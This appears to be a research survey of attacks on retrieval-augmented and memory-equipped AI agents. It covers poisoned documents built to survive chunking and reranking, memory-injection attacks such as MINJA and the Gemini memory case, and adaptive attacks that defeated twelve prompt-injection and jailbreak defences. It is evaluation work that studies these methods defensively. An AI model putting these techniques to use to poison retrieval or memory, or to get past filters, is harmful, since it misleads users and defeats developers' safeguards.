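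Zou and colleagues therefore built each document from two parts. The opening gets the document retrieved, and in the simplest version it repeats the target question word for word. The rest steers the answer with a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presents the false answer as fact. The attacker tests the passage by giving it to a model along with the question, and if the model doesn't repeat the false answer, GPT-4 writes another. For questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, this took fewer than two attempts on average. The attacker doesn't need to see the document collection, the retriever or the model that will answer.

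Adding five poisoned documents per question to a collection of 2.7 million texts led Google's PaLM 2 to give the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of 100 target questions. Each document opened with the target question, followed by a false passage. Documents containing only the question made up all of the retrieved documents but succeeded for 3 per cent of questions. Documents containing only the false passage made up about half of those retrieved and succeeded for 69 per cent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the false passage alone succeeded every time.

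The conditions favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five documents and the attacker supplied five, so on average 96 per cent of the retrieved documents were false. The system also stored each short document whole and had no reranker.

### How chunking separates the parts

A system that retrieves chunks instead of whole documents may separate the text that gets a poisoned document retrieved from the text that makes the false claim. Suppose an attacker wants a travel assistant to say that a certain hotel has no airport shuttle. The poisoned document opens with the question a traveller would ask, followed by a short false history of the shuttle that ends with its closure. If a chunk boundary falls in the middle, the first chunk contains the hotel's name and the question but no answer. The second contains the closure but not the hotel's name, so the system retrieves only the first chunk,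 which is harmless.

Chunking that separates the opening question from the answer could greatly reduce the attacker's success rate. When Zou and colleagues tested the question without the answer, it succeeded only 3 per cent of the time. The attacker can't simply write the text to fit the chunk boundaries, because the developer chooses the chunk size and doesn't publish it. If the poison is inside a longer page, its position on the page also affects where it is cut.

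A reranker is another obstacle for a poisoned chunk. Unlike most retrievers, it processes the question and the chunk together, so it can give a low score to a chunk that shares the question's words but doesn't answer the question.

### A fall from 88 to 13 per cent

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li et al., June 2026) tested PoisonedRAG with and without these obstacles. It also tested its own new attack and Joint-GCG, which uses gradients to optimise a document for the retriever and the answering model at once. The table shows the share of target questions from Natural Questions for which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer.

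| Attack | Retriever and model only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| Nie and colleagues' redesigned attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The pattern was similar for all six answering models and three question collections. In the full pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 12 to 17 per cent of questions, Joint-GCG for 27 to 37 per cent and the redesigned attack for 89 to 96 per cent.

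To explain the fall, Nie and colleagues defined a signal retention rate, which measures how much of a document's match with the question survives in its best chunk:

retention rate = (similarity of the best chunk to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

If the whole document has a similarity of 0.80 and its best chunk has 0.24, the rate is 0.30. In tests, a reranker reliably kept a chunk only if the rate was at least 0.70. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median rate was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG and 0.297 for Joint-GCG, and every document from both attacks fell below 0.70. The redesigned attack had a median rate of 0.807, and 7 per cent of its documents fell below 0.70.

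These measurements are hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG's design. Each document begins with the complete question, so the first chunk should match the question about as well as the whole document does, giving a rate close to 1. Even with 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's median rate was only about 0.71. Zou and colleagues' original documents were roughly 250 characters long, so each would fit into one such chunk and have a rate of exactly 1. Nie and colleagues therefore seem to have used longer documents, and the fall to 13 per cent may not apply to the originals.

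The retention rate also doesn't account for the part of the attack that steers the model's answer. A chunk containing only the question would have a high retention rate but would almost never change the answer.

### An attack designed for unknown chunk sizes

Nie and colleagues' attack starts with a draft by GPT-4o, which argues for the false answer in passages that each make sense alone. Software then replaces words in the draft, step by step, to increase the average of

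λ₁R + λ₂K + λ₃H − λ₄B

over many ways of cutting the document into chunks. R is the chunk's similarity to the question, K is its score from a reranker, and H measures how closely the individual words in the chunk relate to the question. B is the change in similarity when the chunk's boundaries move by a random amount, so subtracting it favours text that doesn't depend on an exact cut. The λs are weights, and the reranker's score has the largest.

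This is expectation over transformation, with chunk sizes in place of the turtle's viewing angles. Like those angles, the chunk size the developer chooses doesn't depend on what the attacker writes. To get past the cutoffs in retrieval and reranking, the attack optimises the underlying scores, which change gradually.

The formula has no term that measures the final answer. The optimisation gets the text into the context, but whether the text then persuades the model depends on the draft.

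Nie and colleagues removed terms from the formula to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of Natural Questions targets for which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in the full pipeline.

| Version of the attack | Success |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 92.2% |
| Without boundary changes (B) | 61.3% |
| Without the reranker's score (K) | 55.8% |
| Without word relevance (H) | 43.4% |
| Similarity to the question only (R) | 14.2% |

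An attack optimised for retrieval alone did about as badly as PoisonedRAG, even though it started from a draft written to withstand chunking. The order of the table's other rows is less certain, because the paper's text contradicts the table. According to the text, the reranker's score matters most, and removing word relevance causes a drop of 19 percentage points. In the table, that drop is 49 points, which is larger than the drop from removing the reranker's score.

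The attacker has to approximate most of the target system. In the main version, the attacker optimises against surrogate models from the same families as the target's, and averages over possible chunk sizes because the real one is unknown. A weaker attacker can use numerical scores from the reranker. For attackers without a matching reranker, Nie and colleagues recommend one trained on public search data. They say attacks transfer well between rerankers, but the table they cite, shown above, doesn't compare surrogates with different targets. The 92 per cent rate therefore applies to an attacker with good surrogates, and the rate with poor ones is unknown.

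### What other studies confirm

Nie and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated the whole experiment, though other researchers have tested parts of the explanation.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two small rerankers on ordinary documents only. Before reranking, they added the target question to every candidate document, so that a poisoned document no longer stood out by containing it. With Llama 3 8B answering Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6 per cent of questions to 34.8 per cent with one reranker and 31.6 per cent with the other. The success rate of one version of CorruptRAG, an attack that uses a single document per question, fell from 85.8 per cent to 3 and 7 per cent.

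The false passage without the opening question fell much less, from 37 per cent to 27.6 and 30.2 per cent. With the rerankers in place, the opening question that had got PoisonedRAG's text retrieved added only 1 to 7 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues then redesigned the attack too. In their version, a language model writes a focused, confident passage in the style of an encyclopedia, and software changes about 1 per cent of the text, character by character, to raise the score the reranker gives it. They report that this restored a high success rate, even with one poisoned document per question. Two groups have now found that reranking stops much of the older attack, but that an attacker who optimises for the reranker can succeed again.

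The evidence on chunking is weaker. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 versions of a document assistant, using chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. Neither chunk size nor the overlap between chunks was among the five strongest influences on whether a poisoned document reached the context. The fifth-strongest changed that chance by 4 percentage points on average, so chunk size and overlap each changed it by no more than that. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised it by 9 points, and following links between documents instead of matching words lowered it by 17.

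Chunks of 512 tokens hold several hundred words, so a short poisoned passage usually stays in one piece, but Nie and colleagues' largest chunks held about 85 words. Chunking probably stops short poisoned texts only when the chunks are small or a chunk boundary happens to split the text in a bad place.

### A model trained to write the poison

Nie and colleagues optimise each document separately. In an earlier paper, *Confundo* (February 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues instead trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write poisoned text for any question and false answer. Their attacker knows nothing about the target system and never sends it a query.

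Hu and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several texts for a question, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A text scores well if it shares words with the question, three public retrieval models place it close to the question, it makes a surrogate language model give the false answer, and it reads fluently. To prepare for rewording of the question, they score each text against several paraphrases. To prepare for chunking, they split the text at a random point, score both pieces and keep the better score. The model therefore learns to write texts in which at least one piece works by itself, wherever the text is split.

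The resulting texts are about 31 words long, and the attacker needs only one per question. Hu and colleagues hid them in longer documents and tested them on a system with chunks of 128 tokens (about 100 words) that passed three chunks to Llama 3 8B. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the system gave the attacker's answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the best of four older attacks. Confundo's rate stayed between 86 and 92 per cent when other models, including Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers.

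The gap widened when users reworded their questions. Confundo's success fell by 7 per cent, while that of the older attacks fell by a further 40 to 50 per cent. An attack that copies the expected question into the document depends on users typing something close to that question.

Hu and colleagues also tested their attack without what they call pipeline optimisation. The system still retrieved the poisoned text for 91 per cent of questions, but the attack's success rate with Llama 3 8B fell from 88 to 59 per cent. Most of the loss came after retrieval, presumably because the retrieved chunk no longer contained enough of the false claim. A retention rate like Nie and colleagues' would not show this kind of damage.

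The generator also worked on unfamiliar questions. On questions about news articles, its success rate was 83 per cent for those used in training and 74 per cent for new ones. A generator trained only on Harry Potter reached 78 per cent on the same new questions. An attacker can therefore train a generator once and then produce poisoned documents with little further effort.

Hu and colleagues warn that developers who test their systems with the older attacks will see weak effects and may develop "a false sense of security". They also say that earlier studies greatly overestimated how well those attacks would work in practice. Both can be true, because the older attacks were weaker than those studies suggested and so could not show how vulnerable the systems were.

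### A layered defence that depended on one clue

A defence can fail in the same way as a pipeline that was never meant to stop attacks. In July 2026, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues tested their own three-layer defence in *TriShieldRAG*. A screen checks each document for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns. A trust score then ranks the retrieved documents by source, agreement with one another and relevance. Finally, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer the question and vote.

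The defence cut the share of Natural Questions targets answered wrongly in the attacker's favour from 79 to 1 per cent when tested against the original PoisonedRAG documents. Nearly all of that reduction came from the screen, which relied only on the copy of the user's question at the start of each document. That copy gave every poisoned document a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the minimum score for blocking.

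Mohanty and colleagues then reformatted the documents by leaving out the copied question and giving each one an ordinary title. They wrote no new poison, ran no optimisation and never used the retriever. All 500 documents passed the screen in each of three collections. The table shows the share of target questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Question collection | Attack | No defence | Three layers |
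|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Reformatted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Reformatted | 86% | 85% |

Removing the copied question let the attack evade the screen, but lowered its success rate against the undefended system by 23 percentage points on Natural Questions and by only 3 on HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues had found the same difference between the collections when they tested the false passage alone. Both losses were far smaller than the gain against the defended system.

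The other two layers failed because they judged the retrieved documents as a group. Poisoned documents that support the same false claim share a lot of vocabulary, so they appear to agree. Mohanty and colleagues expected the agreement score to favour honest documents as long as they were the majority. On Natural Questions, it began to favour the poisoned ones once about 21 per cent of the retrieved documents were false. The vote had a similar weakness because all three models read the same documents. When all five documents were false, the models agreed more than at any other level of poisoning, and the attack succeeded for 99 per cent of questions.

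It is less clear why the defended system did worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues blame a step that discards the least trusted documents when the models disagree, which they say removed honest evidence. Yet by their count, this step discarded honest documents most often when there was no attack, and never when three or more of the five documents were false. The defended system also didn't do worse than the undefended one on HotpotQA. The defense failed to protect the system on both collections, although the experiments used only one retriever and one set of three models.

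### Obstacles that still lowered success

PoisonedRAG failed for 87 per cent of questions on Nie and colleagues' full pipeline. Once the attack took chunking and reranking into account, the pipeline gave the attacker's answer to 92 per cent of questions. The early failure showed that the attack didn't suit the pipeline, and a developer would have been wrong to treat it as a measure of the pipeline's safety. Mohanty and colleagues' result illustrates this more clearly, since someone who had only read a description of the screen could have made the changes that defeated it.

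Some systems use late chunking, which can still weaken a redesigned attack. A model processes the whole document before the system divides it, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. This dilutes the effect of a passage that was written to match the question on its own. With 128-character chunks, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded on 70 to 77 per cent of questions under late chunking, compared with 80 to 86 per cent under ordinary chunking. With 512-character chunks, the difference almost disappeared.

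Four defences lowered the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o from 92 per cent to between 69 and 84 per cent. The most effective was TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters among the retrieved documents and has the model resolve conflicts between them. Hu and colleagues' attack fell from 88 to 78 per cent with a reranker, and to 73 per cent when the system paraphrased both the question and the retrieved chunks. Larger chunks also weakened it slightly, because more ordinary text surrounded the short poison, but they made Nie and colleagues' attack more successful, so a developer can't count on chunk size to stop both.

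When Pereira and colleagues added a second, clean copy of the document collection, poisoned documents also tended to rank lower, but poisoning both copies removed most of that effect.

Neither group optimised its attack to beat these defences. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that deliberately splits each document into fragments and averages the vectors of different combinations, so that a few poisoned fragments have less influence on retrieval. They argue that an attacker would struggle to adapt, because the poison would need an unusually large vector to dominate the average. But the defence assumes that most fragments are clean, and Nie and colleagues' attack tries to put a complete message in every chunk. Nie and colleagues didn't include this defence among the four they tested.

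## Agents whose memory an attacker can write to

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false or hostile content that changes what it does in later sessions. An attacker has to get a file into a document collection to poison it, but an agent with long-term memory saves its own records as it works, so the attacker may only need to show it something it will save.

The travel assistant in the earlier example, which saved a false preference for a hotel chain, could still act on that preference weeks later. By then the hotel's page is no longer in the context, and the saved entry may not show that the preference came from an outsider.

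For an attack through memory to work, the agent must read the attacker's text, store it, recall it in a later session and act on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which text gets stored. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may have standing instructions from its developer to save whatever seems useful, which can lead it to save a plausible false fact. It may condense a long conversation to save space, and a claim that appears several times is then more likely to be kept. Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, so a harmful step can be repeated whenever the procedure runs.

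### Planting records by asking questions

An early attack, *AgentPoison* (2024), assumes that the attacker can write records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. It optimises a short trigger phrase so that the vectors of queries containing it are close together and far from those of other queries. The agent retrieves the planted records when the victim's later query contains the trigger, so the attacker also needs some influence over that query.

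Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped both assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, only requires the attacker to send queries and read the replies, as any ordinary user can. The agents they studied save past queries, along with the reasoning that answered them, in a memory shared by all users. For each new query, the agents retrieve the most similar past ones as worked examples.

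In one version, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds several statements that give a plausible reason to look up the second. The agent repeats these statements in its own reasoning, looks up the wrong patient and saves the whole exchange. The attacker then asks again with fewer added statements. The agent now retrieves its earlier mistakes as examples and follows them, so the attacker can keep removing statements until only the question is left. The final record pairs this normal question with the wrong reasoning. Because the question resembles what a doctor would ask, the agent is likely to retrieve the record when a doctor asks about the first patient.

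Dong and colleagues measured planting and later harm separately. The middle column shows the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the intended wrong reasoning. The last column shows the share of later test questions that the agent answered with that reasoning. All of these questions contained the term under attack.

| Agent's task | Records planted | Later answers changed |
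|---|---|---|
| Medical records, swapping patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, swapping drugs | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
| Average | 98.2% | 76.8% |

The test conditions favoured the attacker because the planted records had little competition. The memories started with four records or none, and the 30 or 50 queries from other users never mentioned the term under attack. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate of the patient-swapping attack on test questions fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, while that of the shopping attack hardly changed.

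MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker's queries affect only the attacker. Dong and colleagues reply that someone could hijack the victim's account, but that requires far more access than an ordinary user has.

### Retests with memories already in place

Three studies from 2026 tested MINJA against memories that already held legitimate records. The smallest, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), used one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the attack. With an empty memory, the attack changed the answer in 62 per cent of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. Six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient, cut these rates to 7 per cent and zero.

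Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would work poorly in a hospital with millions of records. However, they sent only two hostile queries per trial, while Dong and colleagues had used 15 different questions for each pair of patients and repeated each with ever shorter additions. Sending four instead of two made little difference, but the success rates rose to 38 and 27 per cent when the agent retrieved ten records, roughly everything in its memory, instead of three.

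In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) used a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries. The agent retrieved a record planted by MINJA for 14 per cent of the victim's queries, or 58 per cent when the entries covered more similar topics. GPT-4o-mini never took the harmful action after reading one. For AgentPoison, the agent retrieved a planted record whenever the query contained the trigger. Some earlier reproductions tested a weaker attack than the one AgentPoison's designers described. Gowda notes that they left the trigger out of the test queries, which lowered the measured retrieval rate to 25 per cent.

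Neither study redesigned MINJA for a crowded memory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the older attacks with a new one built for realistic memory systems in *MemPoison*. They gave a personal, a medical and a financial agent 2,000 legitimate memories each. When the agents stored text unchanged, MINJA altered 6 to 45 per cent of answers. When they used Mem0, which uses a language model to extract and rewrite facts, MINJA altered 3 to 14 per cent and AgentPoison at most 2 per cent.

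Rewriting hurt AgentPoison much as chunking hurt poisoned documents. The language model often dropped the trigger as meaningless, reworded it, or stored it separately from the false claim. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a sentence in which the trigger and the claim depend on each other, so that the model keeps them together. They also optimised the trigger to look like a name, because models tend to copy names exactly. With a single message and a single stored record, their attack altered 91 to 95 per cent of answers on Mem0 and 77 to 90 per cent on two other systems. Without the linking sentence, it failed every time on Mem0. In another test with up to 7,000 legitimate memories, the agent still retrieved the planted record for more than 95 per cent of queries.

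These rates apply only to later queries that contain the trigger, whereas MINJA works on ordinary questions about the patient or product. The attacker might hide the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise, but would then have to reach the victim twice. A large memory is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can do this. These studies did not test how well it would protect against a version of MINJA redesigned for large memories.

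### Outsiders, and a case from Gemini

An outsider can write to an agent's private memory through the emails and documents the agent reads for its user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested this on five agents, each with four language models. The agents started with memories of a simulated five-day working week, then received an email or calendar invitation with a false claim, such as a new address for a colleague. They stored about 98 per cent of these claims and acted on about 60 per cent when the user later made a relevant request.

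How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on how an agent uses its memory. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34 per cent of cases, and a stored record influenced the next session 17 per cent of the time. For HERMES, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves a record only if the model searches for it.

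For emails, web pages and Slack messages, the researchers placed the hostile text directly in the context, labelled as untrusted, so this part tested the first step with a frozen context. They also tested four existing prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84 per cent of texts that contained commands or relied on repetition, but only 42.5 per cent of those that were disguised as facts or records of past work.

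The security researcher Johann Rehberger got a deployed assistant, Google's Gemini, to save false information about the user to its long-term memory. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini generally doesn't use certain sensitive tools while it processes untrusted data. Rehberger got around this with a document containing a delayed instruction, which takes effect only when the user later says something expected. The OECD's public incident database lists the case as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025).

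Rehberger had earlier done the same to ChatGPT. According to Techzine, ChatGPT came to treat its user as 102 years old, and developers responded by restricting changes to long-term memory. One method in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* had worked at least two or three times when Rehberger wrote about it, but not every time. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but they give no success rate and involved no real victim. Microsoft found emails with promotional links that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source, which suggests that some businesses have tried something similar.

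### How long a test has to run

Suppose an attack gets its text stored 30 per cent of the time, and a stored record then causes harm in 5 per cent of later sessions. If a tester checks only the next session, the attack succeeds in 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 per cent of trials. If the tester follows each trial for n sessions, the share with harm in at least one of them is

0.30 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

For 20 sessions this is about 19 per cent, and it approaches 30 per cent as n grows. A test that resets the memory after every session finds no harm, because it deletes the record before the agent can recall it.

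The tester can't work out the 19 per cent from the 1.5 per cent alone. If each session had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of harm, the chance of harm in at least one of 20 sessions would be 26 per cent. The true figure is lower because all the harm falls on the 30 per cent of accounts where the agent stored the text. This clustering also makes long tests in one account misleading. A tester who makes one attempt to plant a record and then watches 100 sessions will see no harm about 70 per cent of the time, usually because the agent never stored the text. If the sessions were independent, that would happen 22 per cent of the time. To estimate the risk, the tester needs many accounts, each with its own attempt.

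Agents with real memory systems show a similar gap between the two measures. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, one per session. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. The memory already held about 48 earlier conversations, and each series had 5 to 60 tasks, with an average of 22. The table compares five memory systems.

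| Memory system | Text stored | Recalled, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Acted on at least once, share of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only about one in 19 later tasks, but it did so at least once in nearly half of the series. The choice of measure can change which system looks safer. In a simpler test with an empty memory and tasks of one kind, the agent acted on a basic version of the text in 15 per cent of later tasks with Letta and 8 per cent with Graphiti. But the text affected 17 per cent of series with Letta and 25 per cent with Graphiti, because the harm with Letta was concentrated in fewer series.

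A test that ends with the first session can miss most successful attacks. In the same simpler setting, the agent with Graphiti obeyed an optimised text immediately in 4 per cent of series and in some later session in 30 per cent.

### Resets, order and delay

Never resetting the memory causes a different problem, since leftovers from one trial affect the next. Dong and colleagues ran MINJA on memories already poisoned by an earlier MINJA attack on a different target. For one pair of patients, the second attack succeeded on 30 per cent of test questions, compared with 50 per cent without the earlier attack. For one pair of drugs, it succeeded on 70 per cent instead of 87. A tester who ran many attacks in one account would therefore have underestimated how often the later ones succeed.

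Torres and colleagues avoided both problems by restoring the same populated memory before each scenario, but not resetting it between the agent storing the claim and the user making a request that might retrieve it. Each trial then covers the whole chain without contaminating the others. A tester can lengthen the chain by adding ordinary sessions in between, as Yang and colleagues did, though each trial then takes longer.

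An attack's success also depends on when the text is inserted. When Yang and colleagues inserted optimised text halfway through a series of similar tasks instead of at the start, the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed it fell from 46 to 7 per cent with Letta but rose slightly, from 21 to 25 per cent, with Mem0. Results from one system, or from one position in the series, therefore can't be assumed to hold for others.

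A stored record can become less dangerous over time, although the invented example assumes that it doesn't. In a test with mixed tasks and no earlier conversations, harm became rarer over time with four of the five systems. With Letta, it stayed at around 15 per cent of tasks even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack, probably because Letta keeps a small core memory permanently in the context. Planted text can also spread, because an agent that obeys a planted record may save an account of what it did, which later serves as a second record. In the test with similar tasks, 63 per cent of A-MEM's recalls of optimised text included such later copies, so deleting the original wouldn't necessarily end the attack.

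Yang and colleagues let the attacker adapt by having a second language model rewrite the hostile text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and reports of whether each attempt had failed at storage, recall or action. In the simpler setting, this raised the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed from 15 to 46 per cent with Letta and from 8 to 9 per cent with Graphiti. But they tuned the text only on agents whose memories started empty, and Letta's score of zero in the table comes from using that text against a full memory. An attacker who tuned the text on full memories might do better.

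## Twelve language-model defences retested by adaptive attackers

The model that rewrote memory attacks after each failure followed a general method of trying a text, seeing how far it got, and revising it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used versions of this method against twelve published defences for language models. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks got past most of the twelve defences in more than 90 per cent of cases.

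The designers had typically tested their defences by replaying a fixed set of known attacks, or by running a general-purpose optimiser with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 retest of image defences, think this is worse than how researchers tested image defences a decade ago.

### The defences and the tests

Some of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and others target prompt injection. The researchers mostly tested each defence the way its designers had. They tested eight on AgentDojo, a simulated office and travel agency where an agent uses tools. For these eight, the last column shows the share of up to 80 scenarios in which an automated search found a successful attack text within 800 attempts. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of Meta SecAlign, which is itself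 a model.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | AgentDojo | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | AgentDojo | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | HarmBench | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | HarmBench | 100% |
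| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Alpaca tasks | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions to injected ones | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Flags suspicious text with a separate model | AgentDojo | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | AgentDojo | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | AgentDojo | 71% |
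| Filtering | Model Armor | Same (Google's commercial product) | AgentDojo | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | OpenPromptInject | Over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | AgentDojo | 89% |

HarmBench contains harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons. In the StruQ test, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

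### Propose, score, select, update

Each attack repeats four steps. The attacker proposes texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates its method or its collection of texts.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, and these ratings guide the search before any attempt succeeds. The program groups attempts by length and by how much they differ from one another, then keeps the best in each group so that the search doesn't narrow to a single idea too early.

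The reinforcement-learning attack uses the scores to train the attacking model itself. The model gets five tries at each case, sees the score after every try, and repeats this in 32 separate sessions. Against Data Sentinel, the model had no success at first, then by chance produced a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They typed text into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so people kept improving attacks that had already worked.

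Nasr and colleagues recommend these three methods over gradients for attacking text. Words are discrete, so a gradient attack has to adjust the numerical vectors that represent tokens and then replace the result with a nearby real token. Even a small change of wording can also shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. The researchers used a gradient attack only against RPO, where it succeeded in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for reinforcement learning.

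Gradient methods may be more effective than this suggests. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new algorithms for optimising strings of tokens. The best reached a 100 per cent success rate against the large version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82 per cent for the strongest existing algorithm after tuning. However, these methods need the model's weights, which are public for Meta SecAlign but not for most commercial models.

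### How AgentDojo attacks a tool's output

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to Slack and to find her email address on her website. The agent uses a tool to fetch the page, which contains the attacker's text. Ordinary code then checks whether, for example, the agent has sent a message to the attacker. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

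AgentDojo's designers listed the tool calls that each user task needs and put the hostile text where those calls would retrieve it, so AgentDojo doesn't test whether the text reaches the agent. In this respect it resembles a frozen-context test, but the simulation is live after the agent reads the text. The agent chooses its next tool, the tool changes the stored emails or bookings, and the result enters the context and can affect the agent's next choice. Some of the attackers' goals take up to 20 steps.

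In one simple defence, the agent picks the tools that the user's task requires before reading any outside data, and gives up the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of a fixed attack to 7.5 per cent. In 17 per cent of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. In the other 83 per cent, the attack can succeed only if the attacker's text makes the agent call a tool that the user's task didn't need.

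The live part has limits. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the user tasks in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks mostly don't depend on what the tools return, so attackers can use ready-made templates. An agent that has to decide what to do next from the pages it reads would give an attacker more ways to influence it, and would be harder to protect with a fixed list of tools. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the hostile text sometimes replaces information the user's task needs, such as the contents of a bill the agent is supposed to pay. The agent then fails the task even if it resists the attack.

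An agent can also look secure because it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack for this reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can test whether an agent is capable enough by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary request.

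### Fixed attacks against adaptive ones

AgentDojo comes with a fixed message that tells the agent to do something important before the user's task. With Meta SecAlign as the agent's model, this message succeeded against Spotlighting in 1 per cent of scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in 99 per cent. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and the search attack raised that rate to 96 per cent.

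The fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a fixed test couldn't have shown whether any of the defences helped that model. Search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios with no defence, 69 per cent with Prompt Sandwiching and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting offers no more protection than having no defence. The Spotlighting result on GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit that conclusion, although they also say the search varies a lot from run to run.

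PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74 per cent of these tasks without a defence and 39 per cent with PIGuard. A filter adjusted to let more ordinary work through might also let more attacks through.

In these comparisons, the search attack can adapt its text and also gets up to 800 attempts, while the fixed message gets one, so the effect of adapting can't be separated from the effect of repeated attempts. Tests by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), come closer to separating them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the testers wrote new attacks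 using some of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11 per cent with the strongest existing attack to 81 per cent with the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the user will ask.

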